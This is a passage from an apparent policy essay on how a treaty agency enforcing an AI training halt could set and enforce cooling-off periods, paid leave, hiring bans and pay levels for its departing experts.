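Suppose the agency employs 300 experts at $200,000 each and 15% leave every year. If all 45 leavers receive two years of paid leave, about 90 people are on leave at any time. They cost $18 million a year, or 30% of the $60 million salary bill.

A cost of $18 million is large for a public body but small compared with the industry it regulates. By the figures in the MIRI draft, $18 million would buy about 580 H100 chips, and a large data centre may have 100,000. The agency could reduce the cost by paying only leavers who turn down a real offer from a developer. If a third of leavers did so, the cost would fall to $6 million.

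Staff who leave might themselves lose far more. For example, a researcher who could earn $1 million a year at a developer might be considering three years at the agency.

| Choice | Earnings over five years |
|---|---|
| Stay at the developer | $5.0 million |
| Three years at the agency, then straight back | $2.6 million |
| Three years at the agency, then a two-year unpaid ban with other work at $200,000 | $1.0 million |

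Public service already costs this person $2.4 million, and the ban raises that to $4 million. Paid leave at the agency's salary would not help, because the researcher could earn as much at a university. To make up the whole loss, the agency would have to pay each person on leave $1 million a year. If all 90 were in this position, it would pay them $90 million a year, one and a half times what it pays its working staff.

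A ban therefore costs little to people whom developers would not pay much more, but a great deal to the few whom the agency needs most. Some of those few would accept the loss because they think the work is important. A shorter ban might help the agency keep more of them, but it would do less to deter leniency toward developers. If a job at a developer were worth an extra $800,000 a year for ten years, a two-year wait would remove only a fifth of that gain.

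### How quickly AI knowledge ages

That calculation assumes the job offer will still be there after two years, but in a fast-moving field it may not be. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, two-year-old methods need nine times as much compute as current ones, or a hundred times as much if the yearly gain is tenfold. A researcher who has been away for two years might have to settle for a junior post. The ban would then do more to discourage leniency, since the reward might vanish. It would also protect developers' rivals better, because any trade secrets the researcher had seen would be stale. For the same reasons, it would be harder on the researcher than two years without pay.

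An effective halt would make technical knowledge go out of date more slowly. The whitelist is supposed to freeze training methods, so a researcher's skills would stay current through two years away, and so would much of what an inspector knew about a rival's declared methods. A cooling-off period would therefore do less harm to the person's career, but it would also give less protection to the rival's confidential information.

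A former official's inside knowledge goes out of date at different rates. A list of next month's inspections, like those KPMG obtained, is useless in two months, but knowledge of colleagues lasts longer. If 15% of the agency's staff leave each year, 72% of a former official's colleagues will still be there after two years. The agency can make some secrets go out of date sooner by changing its inspection plans and moving its instruments whenever somebody leaves, but it cannot do the same for what former officials know about their colleagues' personalities.

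The end of a halt needs its own rule, because developers would then be trying to hire the agency's advisers. An ordinary hiring ban, counted from the day an adviser left, might expire just as training resumed. For those advisers, the ban should run from the day governments lift the halt. A company racing to restart has much less use for someone who cannot join for two years. A few advisers would lose a great deal of money, and it would be worth compensating them generously.

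### Enforcing a ban across borders

A former US official who breaks a contact ban can go to prison. But an international agency has no prosecutors, and a former inspector might live in one country, work for a company based in another and have signed a contract in a third. The agency could try four methods to enforce a cooling-off period.

The agency could hold back some of its employees' pay until their cooling-off periods end. If it kept 20% of a $200,000 salary for five years, it would owe the leaver $200,000. The prospect of losing that money would deter someone with a modest offer, but a developer offering an extra $800,000 a year could make up for it in three months.

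The agency could write the cooling-off period into its employment contracts. But several frontier developers are based in California, where the law voids most contracts that stop people from taking lawful work. It is unclear whether a court there would make an exception for a treaty agency, so Congress would have to provide one when it put the treaty into American law.

The treaty could instead require governments to impose the restriction on companies, whose offices, bank accounts and chips are within a state's jurisdiction. China already has such a rule for its civil servants. For two years after leaving, or three for those in leading posts, they may not work for businesses directly related to their old duties. The authorities can confiscate what a violator earned, order the employer to dismiss the person, and fine the employer one to five times those earnings. For a salary of $1 million,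 the fine could reach $5 million. A frontier developer might be willing to pay that to hire the right person, so the treaty should also let the agency suspend the company's training approvals.

The American and Chinese governments would each be responsible for punishing their own companies, and either might fail to do so. But each would have a strong reason to expose a company from the other country that hired an inspector too soon. The list of forbidden employers would also need to include trade associations, law firms and consultancies, because a former inspector could serve a developer just as well from an outside firm. Farkas, for example, went to a lobby group rather than a bank.

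Publication is the cheapest method. The agency could keep a public register of each departing expert's former duties, new employer and restrictions. Journalists and rival companies would do much of the checking, and researchers could eventually compare officials' decisions with their later jobs. But publicity is weak on its own. For decades a British committee published its advice to former ministers and senior officials about new jobs but had no power to punish those who ignored it, and the government abolished the committee in October 2025.

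### Long careers and high pay

The agency would need fewer cooling-off periods if fewer people left. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, instead normally limits staff to seven years, partly so that posts circulate among member states. A limit like that forces out about one person in seven each year, close to the 15% assumed above. It would be a poor design for an AI agency, because every inspector would join knowing that they would soon need another job.

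Doubling the experts' pay to $400,000 would cost $60 million a year, more than three times as much as two years of paid leave for everyone who left. The agency would get more for its money, because it would be paying people to work. The higher salary might also attract candidates who would never have considered $200,000. But it would still be less than half of what the most sought-after researchers could earn, so the agency could not rely on pay alone to keep them.

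The agency could raise pay first for the people whose judgement matters most. If 30 of the 300 experts set thresholds, rule on exemptions and advise on ending the halt, an extra $300,000 for each would cost $9 million. The agency could pay part of the increase as a pension that grows sharply after ten years. Japan's outline for its nuclear regulator also called for better pay for specialists, as well as training and periods of study or work abroad.

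Long careers also have drawbacks. Inspectors can grow too familiar with developers or too attached to the halt, and they would lose their technical skills if they never trained a model. Periods of work in the agency's own research division would maintain those skills.

Some experts would still leave, and a few of the best would agree to come only for two or three years. A job ban remains necessary for them, but they could spend the cooling-off period training the next group of inspectors at a university instead of on idle leave. The agency would pay their salaries during this period, and they would have no access to current cases.
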